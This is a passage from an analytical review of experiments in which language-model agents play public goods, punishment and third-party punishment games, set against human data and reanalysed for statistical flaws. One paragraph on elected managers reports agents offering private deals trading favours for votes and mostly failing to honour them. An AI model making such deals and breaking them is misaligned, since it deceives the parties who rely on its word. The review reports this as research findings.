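Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns by how contributions changed over the 15 rounds. The four standard models became increasingly cooperative. One Llama agent gave 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and all 20 by the sixth.

Contributions by o1-mini instead fell, eventually to zero. One of its agents joined the sanctioning institution in round one, gave 10 tokens and, by its own account, ended the round with a payoff of −10.71. To lose that much after giving half its endowment, it must have received at least eight punishment points, or at least 15 if it spent nothing on sanctions itself. It moved to the sanction-free institution, contributed nothing there, and in round six still cited that first round as a reason not to return. In Erfurt, by contrast, members who were punished and stayed in the sanctioning institution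 usually gave more in the next round.

With o3-mini at the low and medium settings, contributions hardly changed. In one medium-setting group, every agent joined the sanctioning institution and gave 10 tokens every round. The agent the researchers followed assigned no rewards or punishments, on the grounds that nobody had deviated. Each agent in such a group earns 46 tokens per round, 6 fewer than if all gave everything. The researchers describe this as rigid rule-following and note that the agent took no account of the final round. However, the prompts they print give the current round number but not the total, so the agent probably could not have known that round 15 was the last. The Erfurt students knew from the start that there would be 30 rounds.

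The fourth pattern is instability, which appeared in o1-preview and in o3-mini at the high setting. One o1-preview agent began in the sanctioning institution but left in round four, reasoning that it could always get 40 tokens outside by contributing nothing. It returned in round eight and received 12 reward tokens. In round nine it received 19 and earned 66 tokens in total, which it attributed to mutual cooperation and rewarding. But full cooperation yields only 52 tokens each, and a one-for-one reward only moves tokens between agents, so at least 14 of the 66 tokens came from other agents' payoffs.

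The two unstable configurations are the two that the researchers ran only once, so the data can't distinguish a model that always swings back and forth from one that happened to do so in a single game. The first pattern also fits its description only loosely. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues associate it with near-unanimous use of the sanctioning institution, but GPT-4o-mini's agents chose the other institution 41 percent of the time.

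### The reasons the agents gave

The researchers had GPT-4o label the agents' written justifications by the kinds of reason they gave. There were 15 labels, and one text could receive several. The researchers checked some of the labels by hand.

The models differed most clearly in their stated reasons for contributions. Increasingly cooperative models referred to fostering cooperation in 91.5 percent of their justifications, compared with 28.1 percent for o1-mini, the only model that increasingly defected. That model mentioned the Nash equilibrium or similar game-theoretic ideas in 35.9 percent of its justifications and free-riding in 28.3 percent, compared with 3.6 percent and 0.1 percent for the increasingly cooperative models.

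When justifying their choice of institution, though, both kinds of model mentioned maximizing payoffs about equally often (94.2 and 94.5 percent). The cooperative models' justifications more often mentioned cooperation (83.1 against 28.7 percent) and control over how the game would go (68.5 against 30.1 percent). More than a quarter of o1-mini's justifications mentioned keeping things simple, which the cooperative models' justifications almost never did.

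Calling one kind of model altruistic and the other selfish would therefore be too simple. The Llama agent that gave all 20 tokens in round six wrote that doing so would maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, this is false for the round itself, since contributing 20 tokens costs the contributor 15.43. The agent added that a high contribution might bring it rewards, which is a sounder argument. But some of the cooperation may rest on a mistake about the payoffs. If so, a model that calculates them correctly would contribute less without caring any less about others.

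Some of the published percentages cannot be right. The researchers report that 6.3 percent of o1-mini's texts about contribution decisions gave any reason in the risk family, but that 20.8 percent gave risk aversion, which belongs to that family. They give no confidence intervals for the figures with this problem. In the table on punishment and reward decisions, most of these figures are also identical to the decimal place for all three of the less cooperative patterns. The contrasts in cooperative, Nash-equilibrium and free-riding arguments for contributions have intervals and look reliable, but the comparisons of why different models punished or rewarded look unreliable.

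The cooperative models mentioned cooperation in 85.3 percent of the texts explaining their sanctions, moral considerations in 35.2 percent, and a wish to avoid retaliation in 30.8 percent. The wish to avoid retaliation may be one reason they preferred rewards, but it is a weak reason in this game because the program reshuffles the agents' numbers every round, so nobody can take revenge on a particular punisher.

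An agent's stated reasons are also only a rough guide to what caused its decision. An agent that has decided to give nothing has to justify that decision, so free-riding arguments will be more common among free-riders, whatever caused their behavior. Agents did not always do what they wrote, either. Late in its game, the o1-preview agent joined the sanctioning institution, stating that it aimed to contribute 20 tokens, and then contributed 10.

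### The robustness checks

The researchers repeated the game with Llama and o1-mini under altered rules, with one run for each change. The table shows average contributions as a percentage of the endowment.

| Version of the game | Llama-3.3-70B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 93.5% | 26.9% |
| Contributions multiplied by 1.2 | 93.7% | 19.8% |
| Contributions multiplied by 2.5 | 94.0% | 7.1% |
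| A punishment point removes 1 token instead of 3 | 94.0% | 30.7% |
| A punishment point costs the giver 3 tokens instead of 1 | 92.3% | 16.7% |
| Endowment of 10 tokens | 94.7% | 49.6% |
| Endowment of 40 tokens | 85.8% | 15.1% |

Llama contributed far more than o1-mini in every version, so the gap between these two models does not depend on the particular numbers in the original game. How much o1-mini contributed does seem to depend on them. It gave least when the multiplier was 2.5, which is odd because a higher multiplier raises the return on contributions, and Gürerk cites an earlier experiment in which people free-rode less when that return was higher. Each version was run only once, so o1-mini's result could be due to chance.

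In the checks, Llama's contributions barely changed when punishment became much weaker or much more expensive, so a strong threat of punishment was probably not what kept them high. No version removed all sanctions or only the rewards, though either change would have been a better test.

In another check, the researchers rewrote the prompts as a story about a community project, in which agents chose between an "Independent" and an "Accountable" group. Llama again contributed about 94 percent. The share of o1-mini's decisions that counted as free-riding fell from 69.3 to 45.7 percent, a large change given that the rules were the same. Its agents still contributed much less than Llama's.

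For the claim that models prefer rewards, the wording of the sanctions matters more than the story around them. The Erfurt students chose between groups A and B and read that they could assign "positive" and "negative" tokens. The agents' prompts describe a sanctioning institution and use the words "punishments" and "rewards", as does the community-project version. A model trained to be helpful and inoffensive may well be more reluctant to assign "punishments" than "negative" tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not test the neutral wording or report punish/reward ratios for any of the altered versions, so their robustness checks do not test the main difference they found between people and models.

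### Comparing like with like

The human average of 18.3 tokens covers only people who were in the sanctioning institution at the time. Those outside it gave 2.9 tokens on average. The models' averages include all agents in both institutions. If 70 to 85 percent of the Erfurt students were in the sanctioning institution in a typical round, all the students together averaged between 13.7 and 16 tokens.

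In Gürerk's later groups, who could punish but not reward, members of the punishment institution contributed an average of 18.7 tokens over the 30 rounds. The average for all participants was 14.5 over the same rounds and 10.9 over the first 15, which is as long as the agents played.

By this measure, Llama contributed considerably more than people did. The other three standard models were closer to the human level, although their averages of 13.71 to 14.88 tokens look well below the human figure in the first table.

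The share of people choosing the sanctioning institution rose from 36.9 percent in the first round to 92.9 percent in the last of 30 rounds, whereas the models' percentages are averages over the whole game. Llama's 99.62 percent means that its agents chose the sanction-free institution in 2 of 525 decisions, so at least 33 of the 35 agents were in the sanctioning institution from the first round. Llama's agents therefore hardly migrated, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that Llama closely mirrored people's near-total migration. Nearly all of the agents started in the institution that most people joined only later. Even in the replication by Lo Iacono and colleagues, where people were less reluctant than in Erfurt, only 53 to 69 percent chose the sanctioning institution at the start.

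The figures for high contributors also differ in what they measure. The human figure of 86.1 percent is the share of the sanctioning institution's members who gave all 20 tokens from round 10 onwards. For the models, the column counts any contribution of 15 tokens or more, in either institution, from round one. Llama's 92.19 percent is therefore based on a less demanding standard than the human figure.

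The games also differed. With everyone in one institution, each contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to the contributor in a group of seven agents and 0.13 in a group of twelve people, so the agents lost less by contributing. The rule in the human experiment that a lone member makes no decisions may not have applied to the agents. In round 14, the o1-preview agent calculated that it would earn 52 tokens, the same as under full cooperation, if it were alone in the sanctioning institution and contributed everything.

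The seven replication laboratories show better how much people vary. Average final-round contributions by members and outsiders combined ranged from about 10 tokens in Valencia and Oxford to about 19 in Zurich. Llama's whole-game average is higher than the final-round average in six of the seven cities. All four standard models fall within the human range, but so does o3-mini at the medium and high settings. The range is so wide that falling within it is weak evidence that a model behaves like people.

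### Contributions inside and outside the institution

In Erfurt, people gave generously inside the sanctioning institution and very little outside it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not report the agents' contributions by institution, but the totals in their table limit what they could have been.

GPT-4o-mini's agents chose the sanctioning institution in 309 of 525 decisions and made 438 contributions of 15 tokens or more. Even if all 309 contributions inside the institution were that high, at least 129 of the 216 outside it were too. So these agents usually contributed a lot even where nobody could punish or reward them. By the same reasoning, agents running o3-mini at the low setting gave more than 5 tokens in at least 87 percent of their decisions outside the institution.

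Three of the reasoning configurations look quite different. The table below shows how often their agents free-rode and how often they were outside the sanctioning institution.

| Model | Decisions in all | Outside the sanctioning institution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 525 | 378 | 364 |
| o1-preview | 105 | 55 | 54 |
| o3-mini, high | 105 | 31 | 31 |

The two counts are so close for each model that the free-riders were probably mostly the agents in the sanction-free institution. The o1-preview agent's notes fit this. It wrote that agents there consistently gave nothing, while those in the other institution had consistently given 20 in earlier rounds.

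If agents outside the sanctioning institution gave nothing, its members gave about 19 tokens on average with o1-mini and o1-preview, and about 18 with o3-mini at the high setting. These are upper limits, because any contributions made outside would lower them. But they are the right figures to compare with the human figure of 18.3, which also covers only members.

On this reading, the models with some of the worst overall results resembled people in one important respect: they contributed where others could sanction them and stopped when others could not. But they ended up in a different institution from people. We can't tell whether the institution made any difference for Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, because hardly any of their agents ever left it.

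### Whether there was anyone to punish

No standard model's agents free-rode, so their low punish/reward ratios could mean either that they were unwilling to punish or that they had no free-riders to punish. One Llama agent wrote that the best strategy would be to reward full contributors and "potentially punish those who have not, if there were any". When it first chose the sanctioning institution, it also argued that the threat of sanctions can discourage free-riding. These statements are weak evidence of how the agent would act, but they don't support the idea that the model had no notion of deterrence.

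The reasoning models' groups contained many free-riders, but if most of them were in the sanction-free institution, no one could punish them. In Erfurt, 16 percent of the first members of the sanctioning institution were free-riders, and the other members could punish them immediately.

Lack of opportunity is probably not the whole explanation, since about 47 percent of GPT-4o's contributions were between 6 and 14 tokens and its agents still almost never punished. This evidence is not conclusive, because people mainly punish those who give less than they do, and if all seven agents give 12 tokens, none has given less than the others.

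The human ratio is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.60 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 3.1. The interval is rough, because ratios do not vary symmetrically, but it clearly excludes Llama, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, whose ratios are all below 0.1. It does not exclude the other five configurations. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that all the models strongly preferred rewards, but 47 percent of the sanction points assigned by o3-mini at the high setting were punishments (a ratio of 0.88). Each punishment point took away three tokens and each reward point added one, so these agents removed more tokens than they gave.

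A fairer measure would be how much an agent punishes when it meets a low contributor. Herrmann and colleagues measured this in people by recording how much punishers spent on group members who had given less than the punisher. The program that ran the agents' games stored every contribution and sanction, so researchers could do the same calculation for any group that had low contributors. For models whose groups had none, they could add a scripted player that always gives nothing and see whether the agents punish it, stop rewarding it or carry on as before. Teo examined whom agents punished in a simpler game without a choice of institution, and reports that a model with 32 billion parameters directed its punishment at low contributors.

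### Estimating punishment from payoffs

The ratio also doesn't show how many points an agent gives. An agent that gives 1 punishment point and 20 reward points has the same ratio as one that gives 0.05 punishment points and 1 reward point. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not publish the number of punishment points, but their published payoffs allow a rough estimate.

Without punishment, the average payoff in a round is 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution, because the group gains 0.6 tokens from each token in the pool. Rewards do not change this average, but each punishment point lowers the group's total by 4 tokens. Subtracting the actual average payoff from the payoff without punishment and dividing by 4 gives the average number of punishment points per player per round.

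GPT-4o's agents contributed 13.71 tokens on average and would have earned 40 + 0.6 × 13.71 = 48.23 tokens without punishment, but they earned 48.07. The gap of 0.16 tokens corresponds to 0.04 punishment points per agent per round, or about four points in total over a 15-round game. Llama's agents would have earned 51.23 tokens without punishment but earned 46.83, which corresponds to 1.1 punishment points per agent per round.

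The last column of the next table shows each estimate divided by the share of agents in the sanctioning institution, because only those agents could punish. The figures for people cover only members of that institution.

| Players | Expected payoff without punishment | Actual payoff | Points per player | Points per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.23 | 48.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.60 | 45.71 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
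| o3-mini, low | 45.57 | 43.71 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| o1-preview | 45.54 | 43.49 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.23 | 46.83 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| o3-mini, medium | 46.64 | 41.47 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| o1-mini | 43.23 | 39.83 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.93 | 41.40 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini, high | 47.54 | 36.95 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| People in Erfurt, round 1 | 47.62 | 38.10 | – | 2.4 |
| People in Erfurt, round 30 | 51.57 | 51.39 | – | 0.05 |

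GPT-4o and Llama have almost the same punish/reward ratio, 0.00 and 0.06, but by this estimate Llama's agents punished more than 25 times as much. GPT-4o-mini's agents punished heavily whenever they were in the sanctioning institution, and this punishment cost each member almost 13 tokens per round. Since they also made high contributions outside the institution, it seems to have done them more harm than good.

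For people, the amount depends on the round. The Erfurt students started at more than two points per member and finished near zero. In the final round of the replication, the estimates range from 0.2 points in Nuremberg to 1.5 in Oxford. After round five, according to Lo Iacono and colleagues, members of the sanctioning institution in Erfurt earned 47.14 tokens on average. Average earnings cannot exceed 52 tokens, so these members assigned at most 1.2 points each per round, and about 1 if they contributed 18.3 tokens.

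That is about as much as Llama's agents punished. The difference between their ratios would then come mostly from rewards. With 1.66 punishment points for every reward point, the students gave well under one reward point each per round. At a ratio of 0.06, Llama's 1.1 punishment points imply about 18 reward points per agent per round, nearly the whole allowance of 20. Llama's agents may therefore have punished about as much as the students did and also spent almost all their spare tokens rewarding each other.

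The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **Every reward reaches somebody.** If an agent paid for a reward but named a player who did not exist, and the program still charged for it, the lost token would look like a quarter of a punishment point. If a tenth of Llama's rewards went astray in this way, the estimate would fall from 1.1 to about 0.8.
- **Everyone receives the second 20 tokens, including those outside the sanctioning institution.** The o1-preview agent's notes support this, since they record payoffs of 40 tokens for agents who contributed nothing there.
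- **The published averages are accurate.** Llama's total over 15 rounds works out at 47.19 tokens per round rather than 46.83, which would lower its estimate to 1.0. For o3-mini at the medium setting, the same correction lowers it from 1.3 to 0.9.

An average can also hide large differences between runs. In round 13 of one game, a Llama agent noted that nobody had yet used the power to punish. If that was typical of its group, the punishment must have occurred mainly in other runs, perhaps in only one or two of the five. The estimate also does not show whom the agents punished. Llama's agents may have punished the few who gave less than the rest, or they may have done the opposite and punished full contributors.

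Rewards as large as those in Llama's games could in principle enforce cooperation without punishment. An agent that stopped contributing would gain 15.43 tokens but lose about 18 if the others then stopped rewarding it. This works only if agents withhold rewards from free-riders, and Llama's games had no free-riders. In rounds where everybody contributed fully, one agent's policy was to reward all the others equally, and it is unknown whether it would have made an exception for an agent that contributed nothing.

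## Benchmark tests of contributions and punishment against human data

Agents that choose both an institution and a contribution are hard to compare with people, because their averages mix the two decisions. A game with a single group avoids this problem and has much more human data. In August 2026, Bin Tareaf used such a game to test twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Four copies of one model played together for ten rounds. Each copy received 20 points per round, and each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every player. Fehr and Gächter had used the same numbers with people.

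### Contributions over ten rounds

Bin Tareaf used averages from published human experiments as the benchmark, in which people contributed about 50 percent of their endowment in the first round and about 15 percent in the tenth.

When an ordinary statistical test finds no difference between two averages, they may be close, or the experiment may have been too small to tell them apart. In an equivalence test, the researcher decides in advance how large a gap would still be negligible, and a model passes only if the data rule out a larger one. For contributions, Bin Tareaf set this margin at 10 percentage points of the endowment, or 2 points out of 20, in either direction. The whole 90 percent confidence interval for the gap has to lie within that margin.

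Llama-3.1-8B, for example, contributed 55 percent in the first round, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across its 30 runs. The interval for the difference between its contribution and people's is about 2 to 8 points, so it passes. With five runs, the number Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used for most of their models, the same average and standard deviation would give an interval of about −5 to 15 points, and the model would fail.

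The number in most of the model names below is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | Matched people in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | no |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | no |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% | yes |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% | yes |
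| Gemma2-9B | 50% | 99% | yes |
| Phi3-mini | 53% | 79% | yes |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 78% | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 97% | yes |
| People | 50% | 15% | |

The table leaves out the twelfth model, a small reasoning model called R1-Distill, because it completed only one run of this game.

Eight of the eleven models matched people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same amount in both, and only Qwen3-32B contributed less. It started at 15 percent, where people finish, and ended at zero, so none of the models that started at the human level then declined as people do.

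Even the first-round matches are weaker than they look. Qwen3-14B and Qwen1.5-7B averaged 50 percent with almost no variation across 30 runs, so nearly every agent must have given exactly 10 points. People reach similar averages with contributions that vary widely. In Erfurt's sanction-free institution, for example, the first-round average combined many free-riders with some high contributors. Half may be an obvious answer when a prompt asks for a number between 0 and 20. Bin Tareaf acknowledges that matching an average is a weaker test than matching a distribution.

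The rules and the software do not explain the lack of a decline. Bin Tareaf ran the same game with a simple program that imitates human conditional cooperators, and its contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent. Contributions from another program, which learns to repeat whatever has paid well, fell by only 3 points. So in a game this short, responding to other players reproduces the human pattern much better than learning from one's own payoffs does.

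This may be partly because the groups consisted of identical copies. Human contributions fall because some members free-ride or because most people give a little less than others do. Four agents that all start at 10 points and exactly match one another will stay at 10. Qwen3-14B's flat contributions could therefore come from agents that match the others exactly or from agents that ignore them and always give half. Matching cannot explain the seven models whose contributions rose, since an average can only rise if somebody gives more than the others gave in the previous round.

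### Groups in which contributions declined

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, did find a decline in cooperation. Groups of three agents played for ten rounds, and each agent could contribute either 10 tokens or nothing. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Cooperation began at about 40 to 60 percent and then fell. Agents in the same group increasingly made the same choice, usually not to contribute.

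Higher returns led to more cooperation. The researchers multiplied contributions by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, so a contributor got back 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97 of each token. Contributing 10 tokens therefore cost the contributor 6.33 tokens at the lowest multiplier and 0.33 at the highest.

Unlike Bin Tareaf, Huynh and colleagues prompted each agent to have a cooperative or a selfish personality. Selfish agents contributed in about 2 percent of their decisions with Claude, 1 percent with Mistral and never with GPT-4o. Even if they made all of their contributions in the first of the ten rounds, at most about 20 percent of them could have contributed in that round, so most of the early cooperation must have come from agents prompted to be cooperative.

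The prompts thus supplied much of the variety that human groups have naturally. The researchers also told the agents that the game would last ten rounds, which gives a selfish player a reason to stop contributing before the end. Either feature could explain the decline. Huynh and colleagues had no human participants and did not test their curves against human data, so the resemblance is only in general shape.

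They also ran every game in English and in Vietnamese. Cooperation usually started higher and declined more smoothly in English, but often dropped steeply in the first few rounds in Vietnamese. Under cooperative instructions, GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large contributed about equally in both.

Huynh and colleagues suggest that English prompts may call up stronger associations with fairness from the training data. But they compared only one English prompt with one Vietnamese prompt, and two English prompts with the same meaning might have given different results too. They would need to test several wordings in each language to attribute the gap to language. The averages also cover only six to ten runs per model.

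### Groups that can punish

Bin Tareaf ran a second version of the game in which agents could punish one another after seeing the contributions. Each point spent removed 3 points from the target, and an agent could spend up to 10 points per target. Fehr and Gächter had found that this option sharply raised people's contributions. Among the nine models that could be compared, final-round contributions fell in four, by as much as 53 percentage points. Teo found a smaller drop in a similar game.

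The models that spent most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions. The rank correlation was −0.84 across eleven models, where −1 would mean the two orderings were exact opposites. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished, and their contributions did not change.

Bin Tareaf concludes that groups of agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to groups of people. The correlation does not establish this, because falling contributions could also lead to more punishment by leaving the group with more low contributors to punish. Herrmann and colleagues separated these two explanations in people by checking what individual low contributors did in the round after they were punished. The same check is possible for the agents, since their transcripts are public.

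Punishment also had little room to raise contributions in five of the eleven models, which already gave at least 89 percent in the last round without it. People who cannot punish end up giving almost nothing, so the threat of punishment can raise their contributions a lot. This difference can explain why contributions did not rise in those five models, but not why some fell so far.

The median model punished heavily, spending 2.5 points per agent per round. Members of the sanctioning institution in Erfurt spent about as much in the first round, before punishment there became rare. The agents' spending removed another 7.5 points from its targets, so each agent lost 10 points per round on average. Full cooperation in this game is worth only 12 points more per agent than no cooperation, so punishment at that rate would destroy most of what a fully cooperative group could gain.

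Larger models also punished when they had no way to reward. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) grouped four agents, one each from Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Mixtral-8x22B. The game again had ten rounds, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4, and each token spent on punishment removed three from its target. Each agent's prompt gave it the sole objective of maximising its own score. In one condition, every agent could also send a single word to the group.

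| Multiplier | Messages | Contribution | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | no | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | no | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With the standard multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions and lowered payoffs. Agents who contributed nothing and never punished would each have earned 200 tokens over ten rounds. The agents in both conditions earned less, although they contributed about half of their tokens or more.

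Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Punishment must have caused the fall in average earnings, because exploitation only moves tokens from one agent to another, and higher contributions make the group richer. Without punishment, each agent would have earned about 258 tokens at the 48 percent contribution rate seen without messages, and about 285 at the 71 percent rate seen with them. Each punishment point costs the group 4 tokens, so the gaps between these figures and actual earnings correspond to about 1.8 points per agent per round without messages and 3.9 with them.

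With the 4.0 multiplier, each contributor in a group of four gets back exactly one token for each token contributed. Contributing therefore costs nothing and greatly benefits the others, so we can learn little from full contribution about how agents handle a social dilemma. The payoff of 480 is also puzzling, because ten rounds of full contribution should bring each agent 800 tokens, unless each agent spent 8 tokens per round punishing full contributors. Madmoun and Lahlou nevertheless describe the result as optimal, which casts some doubt on their other payoffs. Their best-known result, a rise in cooperation from 0 to 96.7 percent after one-word messages, comes from a different game, the stag hunt, in which cooperating pays best if everyone does it.

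Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 were also in the institution-choice experiment, where they gave far more rewards than punishments. In the mixed groups here, nobody could reward, and the group as a whole punished heavily. We don't know which of the four models punished, but part of the earlier preference for rewards may have come from rewards being available.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), by contrast, punishment reinforced cooperation. The agents played the diner's dilemma, in which people split a restaurant bill equally and so are tempted to order expensive dishes. The researchers assigned each agent a strategy, such as punishing anyone who defects, and then let agents copy the strategies of others. The study shows that language models can accurately follow assigned strategies, including rules for punishing, and that such rules work about as mathematical models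 predict. Bin Tareaf let the agents decide when to punish, which is probably why the results differ.

### Punishing unfairness as an outsider

In a public goods game, an agent can punish low contributors only if there are some. Third-party punishment experiments guarantee someone to punish. In them, one player divides money with another, while an outsider watches and may pay to take money away from the divider. The outsider has no stake in the division, so punishing brings no material benefit.

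In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this task to five models and 104 people. In each of 60 trials, a player divided $30. The outsider could accept the division and receive $10, or give up part of the $10 to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The researchers gave each agent an age, an income and other personal characteristics.

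People punished less as divisions became fairer and as punishment became more expensive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came closest to this pattern, though they punished very unfair divisions more often than people did. DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair divisions at almost any price. Llama-3-8B punished often but distinguished less between cases, and Qwen2.5-7B punished little and responded to neither fairness nor cost. Zhou and colleagues describe their agents as sensitive to both fairness and cost, which fits the two GPT models much better than the other three.

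*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment with a similar task and two of the same researchers, compared 4,068 agents with 1,159 people. All four models punished more than people did. People punished gradually more as the division became more unequal. The models punished much more at a split of 16 to 14 than at an equal split, but their punishment changed little as the inequality grew further.

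Cost also affected the language models' punishment decisions less than people's. In a statistical model that predicted who would punish, cost accounted for about 31 percent of the total weight for people and between 11 and 28 percent for the four language models. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more, although Zhou and colleagues had found it among the most human-like. The two experiments used different prompts, and Liu and colleagues also asked their agents to report their emotions before deciding. When they left this question out for a separate set of participants, people and agents both punished less, and the drop was larger for three of the four models than for people.

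GPT-4o almost never punished in the institution-choice experiment, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly gave rewards. Yet both readily punished unfair divisions as third parties, so a general unwillingness to punish cannot explain their behavior in the institution-choice game. Punishing is easier in the third-party task because the unfairness is obvious, the choice is yes or no, nobody can retaliate, and one payment removes everything the divider has. In a public goods game, an agent who sees a contribution of 12 tokens first has to decide whether that is too little.

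Results also depend on how researchers build the agents. People are known to use costly third-party punishment to show they can be trusted. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents reproduced this behavior only when they had both individual personas and an ability to reason about what others think. Most of the public goods experiments described here gave agents neither feature.

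Agents may also object to who does the punishing. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their group should have, in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but always for the system or an overseer to apply. They never proposed that members pay to punish one another, although rules that the researchers obtained by simulated evolution did include such punishment. The agents' preference resembles that of people in Fehr and Williams's experiment, where almost nobody chose ordinary peer punishment and many chose an elected punisher.

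### Elected managers

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave agents such a punisher. Five agents played 20 rounds with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.32. In some versions, one of them was the manager and had 10 tokens per round for punishments and 10 for rewards. Each punishment token took three tokens from its target, and each reward token gave its target three. The manager was permanent, changed every round or was elected every five rounds, depending on the version. The researchers prompted agents to maximise their own earnings.

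Their main claim about enforcement concerns Grok 3, whose cooperation rose from 16 percent without a manager to 100 percent with one. Qwen Plus rose from 0 to between 56 and 76 percent, depending on how the manager got the job. They count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gives 1 token out of 20 is cooperating by their measure, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would call it a free-rider.

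A more serious flaw in the comparison is that only agents in the groups with managers could send messages. A separate experiment by Seyedin and colleagues shows the effect of messages without a manager. The table gives cooperation rates, with average contributions in tokens in brackets.

| Model | No messages, first test | No messages, second test | Public and private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
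| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (10.0) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (19.9) |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% (9.95) | 99.5% (9.95) | 100% (10.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% (12.0) | 55.5% (5.6) | 93% (18.5) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% (8.4) | 97% (9.7) | 100% (15.1) |
| Grok 3 | 16% (1.5) | 4.5% (0.4) | 95% (19.0) |
| Qwen Plus | 0% (0.0) | 0% (0.0) | 62% (5.7) |

Messages alone brought Grok to 95 percent and Qwen to 62 percent. Adding a manager raised Grok's figure by another 5 points and changed Qwen's by between −6 and 14 points. Communication therefore probably accounts for most of the effect that Seyedin and colleagues attribute to enforcement.

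The two columns without messages describe the same conditions, but Gemini's cooperation differs by 40 points between them and DeepSeek's by 33. The researchers ran only two to five games per condition and report no measure of variation, so a difference of 20 points between conditions could easily be due to chance.

Mixed groups, each containing five of the six models, provide a better test of the manager's effect. Agents in every group could send messages, but only some groups had an elected manager. With a manager, every mixture reached 99 to 100 percent cooperation. Without one, the mixture that excluded Qwen still reached 99.5 percent, while the five that included it reached only 80.5 to 90 percent. Managers may therefore help when a group contains persistent free-riders. But a single Qwen agent among four Claude agents cooperated without a manager, and that group reached 99.5 percent.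 Each of these figures comes from two games.

The managers may not have needed to punish. In six further combinations, the researchers put a permanent manager from one model in charge of four workers from another. The managers assigned no punishments or rewards, and cooperation was still between 91 and 100 percent. Gürerk's human teams also contributed more as soon as a leader gained the power to punish. Here again, the effect of the threat cannot be separated from the effect of the messages.

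Elections did little to hold managers to account. Groups of identical agents kept their first elected manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. When the researchers paid the manager a salary of 5 tokens per round, agents from five of the six models offered private deals, typically a favour in return for a vote. Without the salary, only Claude and Qwen did. The parties honoured 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace from beginning to end.

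### Changes in wording

Bin Tareaf also tested how much results depend on the prompt in the public goods game and two other games. Changing the content of the information, for instance by telling the agents that they were self-interested, significantly altered behavior in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changing only its form, for instance by giving the history as prose instead of a table, did so in 8 of 71.

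An agent can reasonably respond to new content, but responses to form are harder to justify, and some were large. When Bin Tareaf presented the agent's persona, a short description of who it is supposed to be, as a table instead of a sentence, Qwen2.5-7B's contributions rose by 21 percentage points. This is about 4 points out of 20, twice the margin in the equivalence test. Layout, which few researchers would think to report, can therefore determine whether a model matches people.

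The absence of a decline in contributions was much more stable. When only the form of the prompt changed, Qwen3-32B's contributions declined in every version and no other model's declined in any. When the content changed, three other models' contributions declined in a minority of versions, and Qwen3-32B's declined in half. Unusual formatting is therefore unlikely to explain why most models failed to follow the human pattern of declining contributions.

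The most striking effects of wording come from other games. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B never cooperated when given a self-interested persona. In a naming game, where 24 agents try to settle on a common name, Phi3-mini's agents agreed in 90 percent of runs before the table format was used for personas, and in none afterward.

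The naming game also exposed a mistake in the original analysis. All the agents had seen the names in the same order, which led six models to agree so quickly that the agents seemed to recall a convention instead of negotiating one. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, agreement took longer in most models, and the agents did have to negotiate.

Madmoun and Lahlou found that the text agents read before a public goods game had a large effect on their earnings. Before the main game, some groups played simpler games and read strategic lessons that Claude Opus 4.1 had written from the results. These groups earned 153.6 tokens on average, compared with 211.7 for groups with no earlier games. When the researchers replaced the lessons with bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully", groups with the same earlier games earned 251.1. Claude had stressed in the lessons that cooperation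 breaks down in short games, and the agents expressed the same pessimism in 62 percent of their written reasons in the main game.

### Changes in payoffs

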